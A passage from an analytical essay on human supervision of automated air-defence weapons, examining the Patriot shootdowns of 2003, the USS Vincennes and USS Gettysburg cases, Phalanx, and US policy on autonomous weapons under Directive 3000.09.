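Cummings cites a 2003 report on the war by the 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command for both her ten-second figure and her criticism of the crews' training. An information paper on air and missile defence, *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), which drew on the same command's after-action review, also supports the point about training. It named training and interoperability problems as possible contributors to friendly fire.

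The ten-second figure is harder to confirm. It does not appear in the British summary, the Defense Science Board's summary or Hawley's account of the two shootdowns. The Ministry of Defence says the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide.

Both figures could be correct if they refer to different things. Ten seconds might be the time available to stop an automatic launch at a ballistic missile, whereas the minute was the time one crew had to judge one track. Cummings doesn't connect her figure to either aircraft, so it isn't evidence of the length of the veto window in either shootdown.

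Later writers have often relied on Cummings for this case. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites an earlier paper of hers in listing the shootdowns among the harms of automation bias. She also misdates the war to 2004, and Sharkey repeats the mistake, so he may have taken the example from her as well.

Whether Patriot counted as a veto system was an open question at the time, and the answer depends on which mode the crew is using. The MIT OpenCourseWare slides from May 2004 list "management by consent or exception" as a topic for discussion and suggest that hardly anyone had studied human supervision of Patriot.

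The two shootdowns can't serve as a natural experiment on the two rules, even though the same weapon operated under both. They differed in the kind of threat the software reported, the state of the launchers and who gave the decisive order.

### Hawley's explanation

Neither shootdown surprised Hawley. He thought such accidents had been likely ever since crews first switched to automatic mode and the Army assumed that nothing else needed to change. He had set out the dangers in a 1992 working paper. A technical specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that he had predicted in that paper everything that happened to Patriot in the war.

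Hawley accuses the Army of trusting the system naively and failing to prepare its crews to supervise it. After the 1991 war, the Army used less experienced crews and trained them less. Hawley thinks it should have done the opposite, because operators need to know an automated system deeply to judge when to intervene. He and his colleagues had also warned that people who move from operating a system to supervising it tend to lose track of the situation and let their skills decay.

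Supervising a Patriot battery is also tedious. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air-defence school, asked how to get operators to be vigilant at the right moment in a job he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers people very poor at staying alert for long periods while little happens, and at keeping the broad awareness they need to step in well.

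He concludes from this that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". US air-defence weapons had to operate under "positive human control", but the Pentagon never clearly defined the phrase, and in his experience a "warm body" at the controls could be enough to meet the requirement.

His conclusion bears on the choice between approval and veto, which makes a difference only when an operator disagrees with the software or hesitates. If training has removed most of that disagreement and hesitation, moving from a veto to approval will prevent few mistakes.

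Figures from the Defense Science Board task force help to explain why crews trusted the software too much. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 friendly flights to every enemy missile. The 60 or so Patriot batteries deployed could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to happen somewhere.

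The two shootdowns amount to about one for every 20,500 sorties, so most crews would never have seen the system fire at a friendly aircraft. They were also two of Patriot's eleven engagements, or 18 per cent. That percentage is closer to what a crew needs to know when the software proposes a shot, because a system can identify nearly every aircraft correctly and still be wrong about a large share of the shots it proposes. It is only a rough figure, since it rests on two errors.

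The Ministry of Defence called the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado "fully trained", while a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database (2004) called them inexperienced. Both could be true, since soldiers can complete every required course without having done the job for long. It therefore isn't clear that the crew were poorly trained in the ordinary sense. The more important weakness was in what the courses taught. A crew who had learned to trust the system and fire early would have been following their training when they fired.

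The explanation therefore involves the organisation as much as the operators. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats Patriot as a case of how organisations can institutionalise automation bias, and contrasts the Army's approach with the Navy's.

Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued 28 air-defence systems in *Meaning-less Human Control* and concluded that automation had moved operators from active control to passive supervision and given them "minimal but impossibly complex roles". They argue that operators need to understand how the system makes targeting decisions, understand the situation around them, and be able to scrutinise the machine's choice. In the F/A-18 case, the tactical director did not understand, at least at the decisive moment, that ready launchers would fire. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked much of the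 second kind of understanding because they were cut off from the wider air picture. The Army would not solve either problem just by requiring someone to press a key before each launch.

Better training alone might not be enough either. Hawley admits he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for people who supervise nearly autonomous weapons. If no realistic amount of training would make them reliable, the fault lies in the design of their job. The British Board also found causes that had nothing to do with the Patriot crew's skill, including the broken transponder and flight routes planned without regard to where the batteries were.

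### What the crews felt and who was held to account

The published accounts contain almost nothing about whether the crews felt accountable. The British Board had statements from US witnesses, but its summary does not quote them on guilt or responsibility. The Defense Science Board's summary covers equipment, procedures and training, and its full report is classified. General Vane's remark about boredom and panic is a senior officer's description of the demands of the job.

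The nearest thing to evidence of how the crew who fired the second missile felt about responsibility is a comment by Hawley. He never believed that they knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18. They had fired at what the system reported as a ballistic missile. If he is right, they may at first have felt no responsibility for a death because they did not know that anyone had died. Their initial reaction would then be little evidence of the effect of a veto, and Hawley does not report how they felt once they found out.

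More is known about official blame. The British and American investigators both found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed their rules of engagement. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told the British Parliament that "no single cause was to blame". In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director for not terminating the engagement after the missile was launched.

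Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted. He accused the board of hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a decision by what people learned afterwards, and argued that in both shootdowns the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The board faulted the director for failing to stop the missile, even though his own order had caused the launch. An officer could evidently be blamed for not using his power to intervene. The recommendation doesn't show how accountable the director felt.

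The Patriot case therefore supports part of the argument about vetoes, because human judgement added little protection when crews relied heavily on the software, had little time and had few ways to check its output. The case doesn't show that a veto made anybody feel less accountable. Nobody published a measure of that feeling, no comparable group worked under approval, and the crew that shot down the Tornado probably did approve the shot. The crews' reliance on the software doesn't show it either, since operators can trust a computer completely when they fire and still feel responsible for the deaths afterwards.

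### Changes after the shootdowns

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this to be practical, so the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. There were no further ballistic missiles to engage. Similar restrictions were still in place when he wrote in 2017.

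The Defense Science Board task force recommended giving operators more oversight and control of the system's major actions, which would require new software, displays and training. It also wanted the military to repair the encrypted IFF channel, which had performed poorly in many training exercises before the war.

The head of RAF Strike Command asked for every aircraft to complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off. He also wanted the Tornado modified to show a cockpit warning whenever its IFF failed. These measures would help a Patriot crew under either firing rule because they make a wrong classification less likely.

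The Army added oversight to the chain of decisions leading to a launch. It also began to train crews on incidents like those of 2003 and to teach them how to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change is the Army's acceptance that the system can be wrong. But he found that training had not become substantially longer and was still shorter than research on expertise suggests for such a complex job.

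## USS Vincennes, 1988, and other shootdowns that a person approved

The firing mode in the Tornado case is still disputed, but there is no dispute about who fired on Iran Air Flight 655. On 3 July 1988, Captain Will Rogers of the cruiser USS Vincennes turned a firing key, and two missiles hit the Airbus over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship would not have fired if he hadn't turned the key, so a default to fire did not cause the shootdown.

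### Aegis and its firing modes

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar to the ship's missiles and to computers that track many aircraft at once. As with Patriot, a crew can set it to wait for approval before firing or to fire by itself. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, wrote in *Appropriate autonomy* (Armed Forces Journal, 2010) that both systems had had fully autonomous modes for decades, because a salvo of missiles can arrive faster than people can respond.

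Montgomery (2019), a US Navy commander, describes requiring an operator's permission to fire as standard procedure in a peacetime navy. *Trust in the Machine* opens with an imagined missile attack on a destroyer in the South China Sea. The captain has set Aegis to wait for permission, the crew react too slowly, and the missiles destroy the ship. The scene illustrates the main argument for giving people only a veto, which is that they may take too long to approve.

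Aegis also left people to classify the target, which Patriot's software does by itself. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked. His comments appear in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), along with the findings of the investigator, Rear Admiral William Fogarty. People on the Vincennes therefore had to classify the target and approve the shot, neither of which a Patriot battery in automatic mode requires.

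### Seven minutes in the combat information centre

The Vincennes and a frigate were fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. Airliners and military aircraft shared the Bandar Abbas airfield. Fogarty reconstructed what followed from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

| Time (GMT) | Distance from ship (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | Event |
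|---|---|---|---|
| 06.47 | 47 | Taking off | Radar detects the aircraft, and an operator labels it unknown and assumed hostile |
| 06.50 | 34 | 6,160 | The identification supervisor reports a transponder code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| 06.51 | 28 | 7,000 | The air-warfare officer tells headquarters that the ship will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06.52 | 20 | 10,000 | Rogers holds fire |
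| 06.53 | 16 | 11,230 | Soon afterwards, a petty officer starts reporting that the aircraft is descending |
| 06.54 | 10 | 12,950 | The missiles launch |
| 06.54 | 8 | 13,500 | The missiles hit |

The airliner sent only a civilian code throughout, so the F-14 code came from somewhere else. The identification supervisor had left his equipment set to the area around Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away from it, and he may have picked up the code from a military aircraft on the ground. One officer jumped up and said that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but nobody else challenged the identification.

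Rogers had known about the aircraft for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire. That is far longer than the minute the Patriot crew had to judge the Tornado, but he spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the consoles. General George Crist, who ran US Central Command and reviewed Fogarty's findings, thought Rogers effectively had less than a minute to decide.

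The approval rule did give Rogers some time. He held fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. His doubt alone delayed the launch while the airliner flew another ten miles, whereas under a veto rule with the same limit he would have had to act to stop it. The airliner climbed almost 3,000 feet in that time, which should have made an attack seem less likely, but Rogers heard that it was descending.

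### The altitude reports and the display

The reports that the aircraft was descending came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who called them out whenever there was a gap on the busy voice circuit and was shouting by the end. His own console would have shown the altitude rising. Fogarty suggested that he might have confused altitude with range, which was falling, or might have read out ranges that others took for altitudes.

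The air-warfare officer, Rogers's main adviser on air threats, passed on the reports without checking the console in front of him. Two Navy medical specialists suggested that "scenario fulfilment" might explain the coordinator's mistake. In this account, once he was sure the aircraft was an attacking fighter, he unconsciously distorted the evidence to fit.

The ship's report that evening still wrongly described the aircraft as descending through 7,800 feet. Fogarty traced one crew member's memory of that figure to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when it was falling into the sea. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe also said at first that the aircraft had been diving and was outside its normal air corridor. It was inside the corridor throughout.

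Fogarty called Aegis's performance excellent and thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. The crew believed one another over the computer's correct data, which is close to the opposite of automation bias. The case is therefore an awkward example for Cummings, whose moral buffer depends on people treating the computer as an authority.

The display was still open to criticism. Rogers and his senior officers followed the battle on four large screens that could not show altitude in real time. For that they had to look at a small console read-out, which Rogers normally left to operators he considered better trained to read it. After visiting a mock-up of the system, Crowe wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Fogarty also recommended an altitude display, and asked the Navy to look into making the identification equipment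 follow a selected aircraft automatically. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, promised changes to the displays.

A system can have accurate sensors and a poor display. The large screens did not show altitude, which helps explain why Rogers did not notice that the reports were wrong. It explains less about the coordinator, who had the correct altitude in front of him.

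The reviewers disagreed about how much the error mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, since the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered any warnings and was low enough to attack. He added that even without the mistaken F-14 report, Rogers would have had to treat the aircraft as a possible enemy.

The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, judged that the same aircraft was not a threat. He considered how far from his ship it would pass, the F-14's capability against ships, the lack of radar signals and past experience. His decision shows that an officer could judge the aircraft correctly in the time available, although it was not heading for his ship.

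### Who answered for Flight 655

Approval made it easy to identify who had decided to fire, but it did not lead to any punishment. Fogarty judged that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, and recommended no disciplinary action against anyone. Crist also supported Rogers but sent the air-warfare officer a non-punitive letter of censure for failing to check the reports. Crowe objected that nobody can double-check every piece of data in combat, and Carlucci ordered the letter withdrawn. Crowe assigned principal responsibility to Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight.

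These judgements excused Rogers because he had relied on his officers, and the air-warfare officer because he had relied on his petty officers. Fogarty attributed much of the petty officers' error to stress. Critics of autonomous weapons often warn that nobody will be answerable for what such weapons do, and something similar happened here even though a person made every decision. The investigators were also insiders, since Fogarty worked for Crist at Central Command, which was responsible for US operations in the Gulf.

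The United States later paid the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability, according to The Black Vault, a website that publishes declassified documents.

The crew's published testimony is about what they believed and whom they trusted. Rogers and the air-warfare officer thought they were firing at a fighter. Rogers said that his confidence in a subordinate had "confirmed to me that the aircraft was, in fact a threat". The air-warfare officer said of the men who reported the descent, "I had no reason to doubt them." Both men were formal parties to the investigation and had good reason to stress how much they had relied on others. Their testimony is evidence that they deferred to others, but it doesn't show how accountable either man felt for the deaths.

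Fogarty mentions a feeling of responsibility once, where he says he thought that having other ships under his control had intensified Rogers's sense of responsibility for defending them. This would have pushed Rogers towards firing. An Iraqi aircraft had attacked USS Stark by mistake the year before, and commanders had since received rules stressing that they need not wait for an enemy to shoot first. Holding fire was the default on the Vincennes, but it may not have felt like the safe choice to a captain under those rules.

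### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea on the night of 21–22 December 2024. The cruiser was escorting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, which had launched strikes on the Houthis in Yemen, and the Houthis had responded with drones and cruise missiles. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, the cruiser fired at two friendly jets within about a minute. Both crew members of the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet.

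The published accounts do not name the Aegis firing mode, but the investigators treated the shots as the captain's decision, which they called "neither reasonable nor prudent" (Breaking Defense, *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*, 2025). They also criticised the crew for relying too heavily on information from the ship's technology.

Much of that technology was failing. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes repeated faults in the ship's IFF equipment and in Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions. The operators on duty did not know the IFF was not working. The crew had also reduced the ship's radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before firing.

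Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave more detail in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote before the Navy published its findings and relied on unnamed informants, so his account is less reliable. According to Eyer, Aegis automatically queries a target before any missile launch and blocks the shot if the target returns a valid friendly code, which in effect gives the machine a veto over the captain. Such a safeguard could encourage a crew to assume that any shot the system allows is safe, which would be dangerous if the IFF were faulty.

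Eyer also reports that one operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions but sent the identification by pressing a button instead of saying it aloud, and the message got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier said over the radio that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act on it. The official investigation similarly found a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser" (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations*, 2025). Nobody on the Vincennes had acted on the officer's suggestion that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, either.

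The admiral commanding the carrier's group, or his watch captain, could have stopped the Gettysburg's attack. Eyer explains that they exercised "command by negation", under which subordinates act on their own authority unless a superior overrules them. This is management by exception, with human subordinates in place of the machine. Air Force Times reports that the watch captain gave no order to hold fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. An immediate order could hardly have prevented the first launch, but it might have prevented the second. Both human safeguards, the Gettysburg captain's approval and his superiors' veto, therefore failed to protect the jets.

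It isn't clear how the Navy punished those involved, because it redacted any penalties. A senior officer told reporters that it had taken "accountability actions" across all the operators. The Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, handed over command in January 2025 after what The Washington Times (2025) describes as a standard two-year tour. The clearest public acceptance of responsibility came from Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, who did not approve the shots and had no immediate chance to veto them. He wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" from poor equipment and limited proficiency.

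The investigators were harder on Hodges than Fogarty had been on Rogers, even though the Vincennes's computers had the correct altitude and the Gettysburg's equipment was faulty. One reason may be that they thought Hodges could have understood the equipment's faults and his crew's weaknesses, and done something about them, whereas Fogarty thought Rogers had very little time to check what his crew told him. Both judgements depended on what the captain could have known, which cannot be determined from a rule requiring his approval.

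### Deference when the default is to hold fire

The crew of the Vincennes deferred to one another, and the crew of the Gettysburg to their equipment. Both captains decided to fire, so a veto rule cannot be the only cause of deference. This is compatible with the argument of Bode and Watts, who count Flight 655 among their cases of failed human control and argue that control is no longer meaningful when speed, complexity and pressure prevent people from deliberating.

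Both crews also worked under a presumption of hostility, which made approval more like a veto. Crowe wrote that Rogers had every right to suspect the aircraft "until proved otherwise", and Eyer says that ships under attack in the Red Sea had to destroy anything not positively identified as friendly. A captain in that position still has to press the key to fire, but he is looking for a reason not to. A fair comparison of approval with veto would have to hold this presumption constant.

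The evidence that the crews distanced themselves from the result is much weaker. Nobody measured how accountable either crew felt, and officers explaining themselves to investigators may emphasise their reliance on others however accountable they feel. If the crews did distance themselves, they did so even though their systems were not set to fire by default.

Requiring a person's approval may still offer some protection, despite the two shootdowns. Investigators study the shots that captains approved, not the ones they declined. In the month before Flight 655, US ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges to approaching aircraft and other contacts, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft. Fogarty lists no shootdown among these challenges. Some of those captains may have held fire only because holding fire required no action.

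## Phalanx and the US rule for weapons that fire unless stopped

The captains in the Gulf could spare an aircraft by doing nothing, because their missiles fired only on an order. Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles at very short range, needs no such order in its automatic mode. Once an operator switches that mode on, the gun fires at whatever its software classes as a threat unless someone stops it.

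### How Phalanx fires

Phalanx is a ship's last defence against a missile that has got past its other weapons. It carries a 20-millimetre gun and its own radars on a single mounting. According to a US military fact sheet, GulfLINK's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, the system itself searches for objects, evaluates whether they are threats, tracks them, fires, assesses whether it has destroyed the target and ceases fire. In a sales brochure, General Dynamics (2024) describes the whole sequence as "completely autonomous". On the Vincennes, by contrast, people had to identify the aircraft before anyone could decide whether to fire at it.

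Operators control the gun from a panel nearby or from another in the ship's combat information centre. In manual mode, the computer identifies a threat and recommends firing, but only the operator can fire the gun. This is approval, or level 5 on the ten-level scale. In automatic mode, the computer goes through the whole sequence without waiting for the operator, who can stop it with a hold-fire control. This is a veto, or level 6, as long as the operator has time to use it. The radar, software and gun are the same in both modes, which makes the system very well suited to an experiment comparing the two rules.

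Sources differ on why a navy would want the automatic mode. According to Military Machine, an enthusiasts' website, a missile skimming the sea leaves only seconds to respond, and no human operator can react fast enough. Michael Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, writes that a person normally controls the gun directly and switches to automatic when there are more threats than a person can track and engage. His account deserves more weight because he is a political scientist who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on autonomous weapons. If he is right, operators can sometimes approve a shot at a single missile in time, and the automatic mode is mainly for attacks by several at once.

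### The seconds available for a veto

Suppose a missile flies at speed *v*, the software announces it as a threat at distance *D*, and the gun opens fire on it at distance *F*. The veto window is then (*D* − *F*) ÷ *v*. The table assumes that *F* is 2 kilometres. Its distances and speeds are round numbers for illustration, not Phalanx's specifications.

| Distance when the threat is announced | Window at 300 metres per second (just below the speed of sound) | Window at 700 metres per second (about twice the speed of sound) |
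|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 27 seconds | 11 seconds |
| 5 km | 10 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 3 km | 3 seconds | 1 second |

An operator in manual mode faces the same limits. If that operator is too slow, a real missile gets closer to the ship before the gun fires, whereas a supervisor who is too slow in automatic mode lets the gun fire at a false alarm.

An operator has much less time to check each missile when several arrive at once. If each track takes three seconds to check and four missiles appear together at 5 kilometres, checking them all takes 12 seconds. At the slower speed the window is ten seconds, so the gun would start firing before the operator had finished checking the fourth.

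The hold-fire control still works after the gun has started firing, but by then it can only limit the damage. General Dynamics gives two rates of fire, 3,000 and 4,500 rounds a minute, or 50 and 75 a second. If a supervisor takes two seconds to realise that the gun is firing at a friendly aircraft and stop it, the gun will have fired 100 rounds at the lower rate or 150 at the higher. At the higher rate, the magazine of 1,550 rounds would be empty in about 21 seconds.

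### USS Missouri and the Japanese destroyer

Phalanx guns have hit friendly forces at least three times. In October 1989, the gun on USS El Paso was firing at a target drone during an exercise when it hit USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer.

In February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraqi forces fired a missile at a group of ships that included the battleship USS Missouri. The Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of reflective material that confuses a missile's radar. By the usual account, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett, two or three miles away, was in an automatic target-acquisition mode. It locked onto the chaff and fired a burst, and four rounds hit the Missouri.

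This case is a better example of a weapon firing by default than either of the Patriot shootdowns, but it doesn't show whether requiring an operator's approval would have changed the outcome. An operator in manual mode would have received the same recommendation to fire while a real missile was in the air, and many would probably have accepted it.

In June 1996, the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down a US Navy A-6 attack aircraft that was towing a target for gunnery practice in the Pacific. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators reportedly concluded that an officer had given the order to fire too early, while the aircraft was still within the gun's range. It is unclear from the usual account whether someone then fired the gun manually or released it to engage by itself. Either way, a person gave an order just before the accident, so the incident is a poor example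 of a failed veto.

Horowitz writes that navies have used Phalanx safely for decades, including recently against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. There have been three known accidents since 1980, but Phalanx is idle nearly all the time, so there are few chances for a mistake. As with Patriot, a fair error rate for the automatic mode would divide wrongful engagements by all its engagements rather than by years at sea.

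The US Army uses the gun on land to shoot down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, a role known as C-RAM. Its crews would make a useful comparison with the Navy's if they had to authorise each engagement. RTX's *Last line of defense*, a manufacturer's page, describes control stations on the newer Block 1B version that let operators "visually track and identify targets before engagement". An operator could use such a picture either to approve a shot or to veto one, so the equipment doesn't show which rule the Army's crews follow. The picture could make either decision better informed, because it gives the operator evidence independent of the software's label.

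### Responsibility for switching on the automatic mode

If the gun can fire before its supervisor has understood the situation, the most important human decision may be the earlier one to switch on the automatic mode. Horowitz bases a general argument on this point. With Phalanx, he finds human judgement in a commander's decision to authorise the system to protect the ship and an operator's decision to switch it into automatic mode. Both decisions come before the gun has selected a target.

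Horowitz applies the same reasoning to weapons that nobody can stop. In one of his examples, a pilot launches a missile that finds its own target with image-recognition software, in an area where communications don't work. Nobody can overrule the missile after launch, but a commander has authorised the use of force and the pilot has decided to fire, as they do with today's radar-guided missiles. In a harder example, uncrewed aircraft are sent to attack enemy bombers and launch their missiles when they identify a bomber. Horowitz would hold the commander who authorised the mission accountable.

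He therefore wants officials to stop describing people as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The phrases suggest that someone monitors each use of force from moment to moment, which is untrue of many ordinary weapons. He thinks the language arguably makes sense only in US nuclear policy, which requires a human in the loop for all actions critical to a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons.

Horowitz is right that a weapon in automatic mode fires only after a human decision, but the decision to switch it on covers a category of targets, most of which don't exist yet. Someone on the Jarrett had decided to defend the ship against missiles, but the weapon fired at a cloud of chaff with a battleship behind it, which nobody on board had decided to do.

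The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that a commander controls an outcome if there is an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not occur in those situations without the order. By this definition, a commander who can order Phalanx's automatic mode switched on controls whether the gun engages whatever meets its criteria. The commander wants the gun to engage only enemy missiles but does not control that outcome, because friendly chaff or a friendly aircraft might also meet the criteria.

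How far the commander should be held responsible then depends on what he or she could have foreseen. An officer who knows that the ship alongside will launch chaff when a missile appears can foresee the danger, and can reasonably be asked why the gun was in automatic mode. An officer who has no reason to expect friendly aircraft in the area has a better excuse. The connection between the order and any particular shot weakens the longer the mode stays on and the more the situation changes.

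Whether the commander feels responsible is a separate question from who ought to answer for a shot, and there are arguments both ways. Switching on a mode is an action, and participants in the pinball experiment felt more like the cause of what they did than of what they let happen. But they knew exactly where the ball would go when they pressed the key, whereas a commander may give the order hours before a shot, with no target in mind, and may regard it as a routine precaution.

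Accountability could also be lost because the commander and the operator can each blame the other. The commander can say that the operator was watching and had a hold-fire control, while the operator can say that the commander chose the mode and that there were only seconds to react. An official inquiry may also base blame on something other than the activating order. The Army board faulted the Patriot tactical director for what he failed to do after giving that order.

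### Directive 3000.09

US policy, in which Horowitz had a part, is close to his view. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a "human in the loop", and Horowitz writes that his office left that phrase out on purpose.

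The directive counts a weapon system as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. This category includes operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems, which let operators intervene and terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

This definition is looser than level 6 of the automation scale and sets no minimum length for the veto window. A gun that has fired 100 rounds before its supervisor stops it could still qualify if the damage so far is acceptable. The directive does not define an acceptable level of damage.

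A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not every aircraft of a given model. The software may find, identify and rank the targets and decide when to fire, as long as the operator keeps control over the choice of target. Approving the only target the software proposes would apparently count as selecting it, although Sharkey considers this arrangement unacceptable for much the same reasons as a limited-time veto.

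*Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that this focus on the weapon itself is outdated. It proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. This definition would cover the error in the Patriot shootdowns, where the misclassification came before any person or machine decided to fire.

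The directive also requires the interface to show clearly which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The order to bring the Patriot launchers to ready went wrong on this point. Good feedback might also help a supervisor feel that a shot was partly theirs, but the rules are meant to help operators make informed decisions, and the directive contains no test of how accountable anyone feels.

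### The exemption for defensive weapons

Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, in addition to the checks that every US weapon goes through. Two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree before formal development begins and again before the weapon enters service, though one of the two under secretaries is a different official the second time. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the requirement if there is an urgent military need.

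The Department of Defense exempts an operator-supervised weapon from this review if it selects and engages only "materiel targets", meaning equipment, and is for local defence of an occupied installation, vehicle or ship. The attacks it defends against must be time-critical or aim to overwhelm the defences by their number. According to Horowitz, Phalanx is exempt because it is purely defensive. Exempt weapons still have to pass testing and legal review.

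The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the earlier version of the directive, worded the limit on targets differently. It allowed supervised weapons to defend crewed bases and vehicles "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". In both versions, the limit restricts which weapons are exempt from senior review. It does not ban autonomous weapons that target people, though people often read it that way. A developer who wants to build a supervised weapon that selects human targets has to go through the review, and officials may approve the weapon.

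The limit also offers less protection than it may seem to, because the equipment that Phalanx fires at may have people inside. General Dynamics lists helicopters, aircraft and small fast boats among the threats it can defend against. Someone who regards a helicopter as equipment could say that the gun selects only materiel when it shoots one down, and could say the same of the A-6 that the Yūgiri hit, which had two people in it.

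The 2023 version added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The case for it is weaker, because a supervisor who hesitates over a threat to an empty boat puts only the boat at risk. Sailors may die if a Phalanx operator hesitates over a real missile, which is a strong reason to let that gun fire by default. Yet the new exemption, unlike the first, does not require that the attack be time-critical or overwhelming.

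Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, criticised the new directive for shortcomings similar to those of the old one. It pointed out that the policy doesn't cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones, and urged the government to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent.

The exemption nonetheless rests on a reasonable argument that a veto is enough when there is little warning. An incoming missile has nobody aboard and will kill people unless it is stopped, and the gun covers only a small area around the ship. Mistakenly holding fire is therefore likely to lead to more deaths than mistakenly firing. The argument is strongest when the ship is alone at sea and weaker when friendly ships and aircraft are close by, as they were in all three accidents. Ships that need defending often sail in groups. The argument also does not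 depend on supervisors feeling accountable, so someone could accept that a veto makes them feel less accountable and still favor it to save a crew.

### The update ordered in 2026

The definitions and exemptions in the 2023 directive may soon change, or may have changed already. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defence secretary until 3 September to issue an update and ordered a review every year after that. In late July, Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) described the update as still pending.

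The memorandum, which gives some indication of what the administration wants, calls for rapid adoption of AI and for weapons policy that respects the chain of command. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. This definition does not require approval in advance. A supervisor with a veto could meet it, and so could one who can correct the system only after its first mistake.

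Nguyen and Horowitz, in an assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations, note that the memorandum makes the military chain of command, rather than external regulators, accountable for the use of AI. This fits the view that the commander who authorises a weapon should answer for it. The arrangement would be less reassuring if commanders came to see switching on an automatic mode as a formality.

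In a letter about the update, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the department would balance rapid adoption against the risk that adversaries might manipulate autonomous weapons into causing friendly fire or harming civilians. The question matters for weapons that fire by default, because if an enemy makes a friendly aircraft look like a missile, an automatic gun will fire on it unless the supervisor intervenes in time. If the gun needed approval to fire, the enemy would also have to convince an operator to give it.

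### Strict control by default, with exceptions

The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini reject a single level of human control for every weapon. A rule that a commander's planning is always sufficient would let a weapon keep searching for hours after the situation had changed. Their example is the Israeli Harpy, which can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars. In that time, an enemy might move a mobile radar next to a school. But a rule against all autonomy would prohibit systems such as Phalanx that few people object to when crews use them against missiles and shells.

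They start instead from a strict default. Using a slightly modified version of Sharkey's five levels, they would require a person to either select the target or choose from several that a program suggests. States could then agree on exceptions, written as rules of the form "if the weapon has these properties, then it needs this level of control". The properties concern what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works.

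| Weapon or use | Human control they would accept or require |
|---|---|
| Purely defensive weapon that engages only objects | A veto may be enough |
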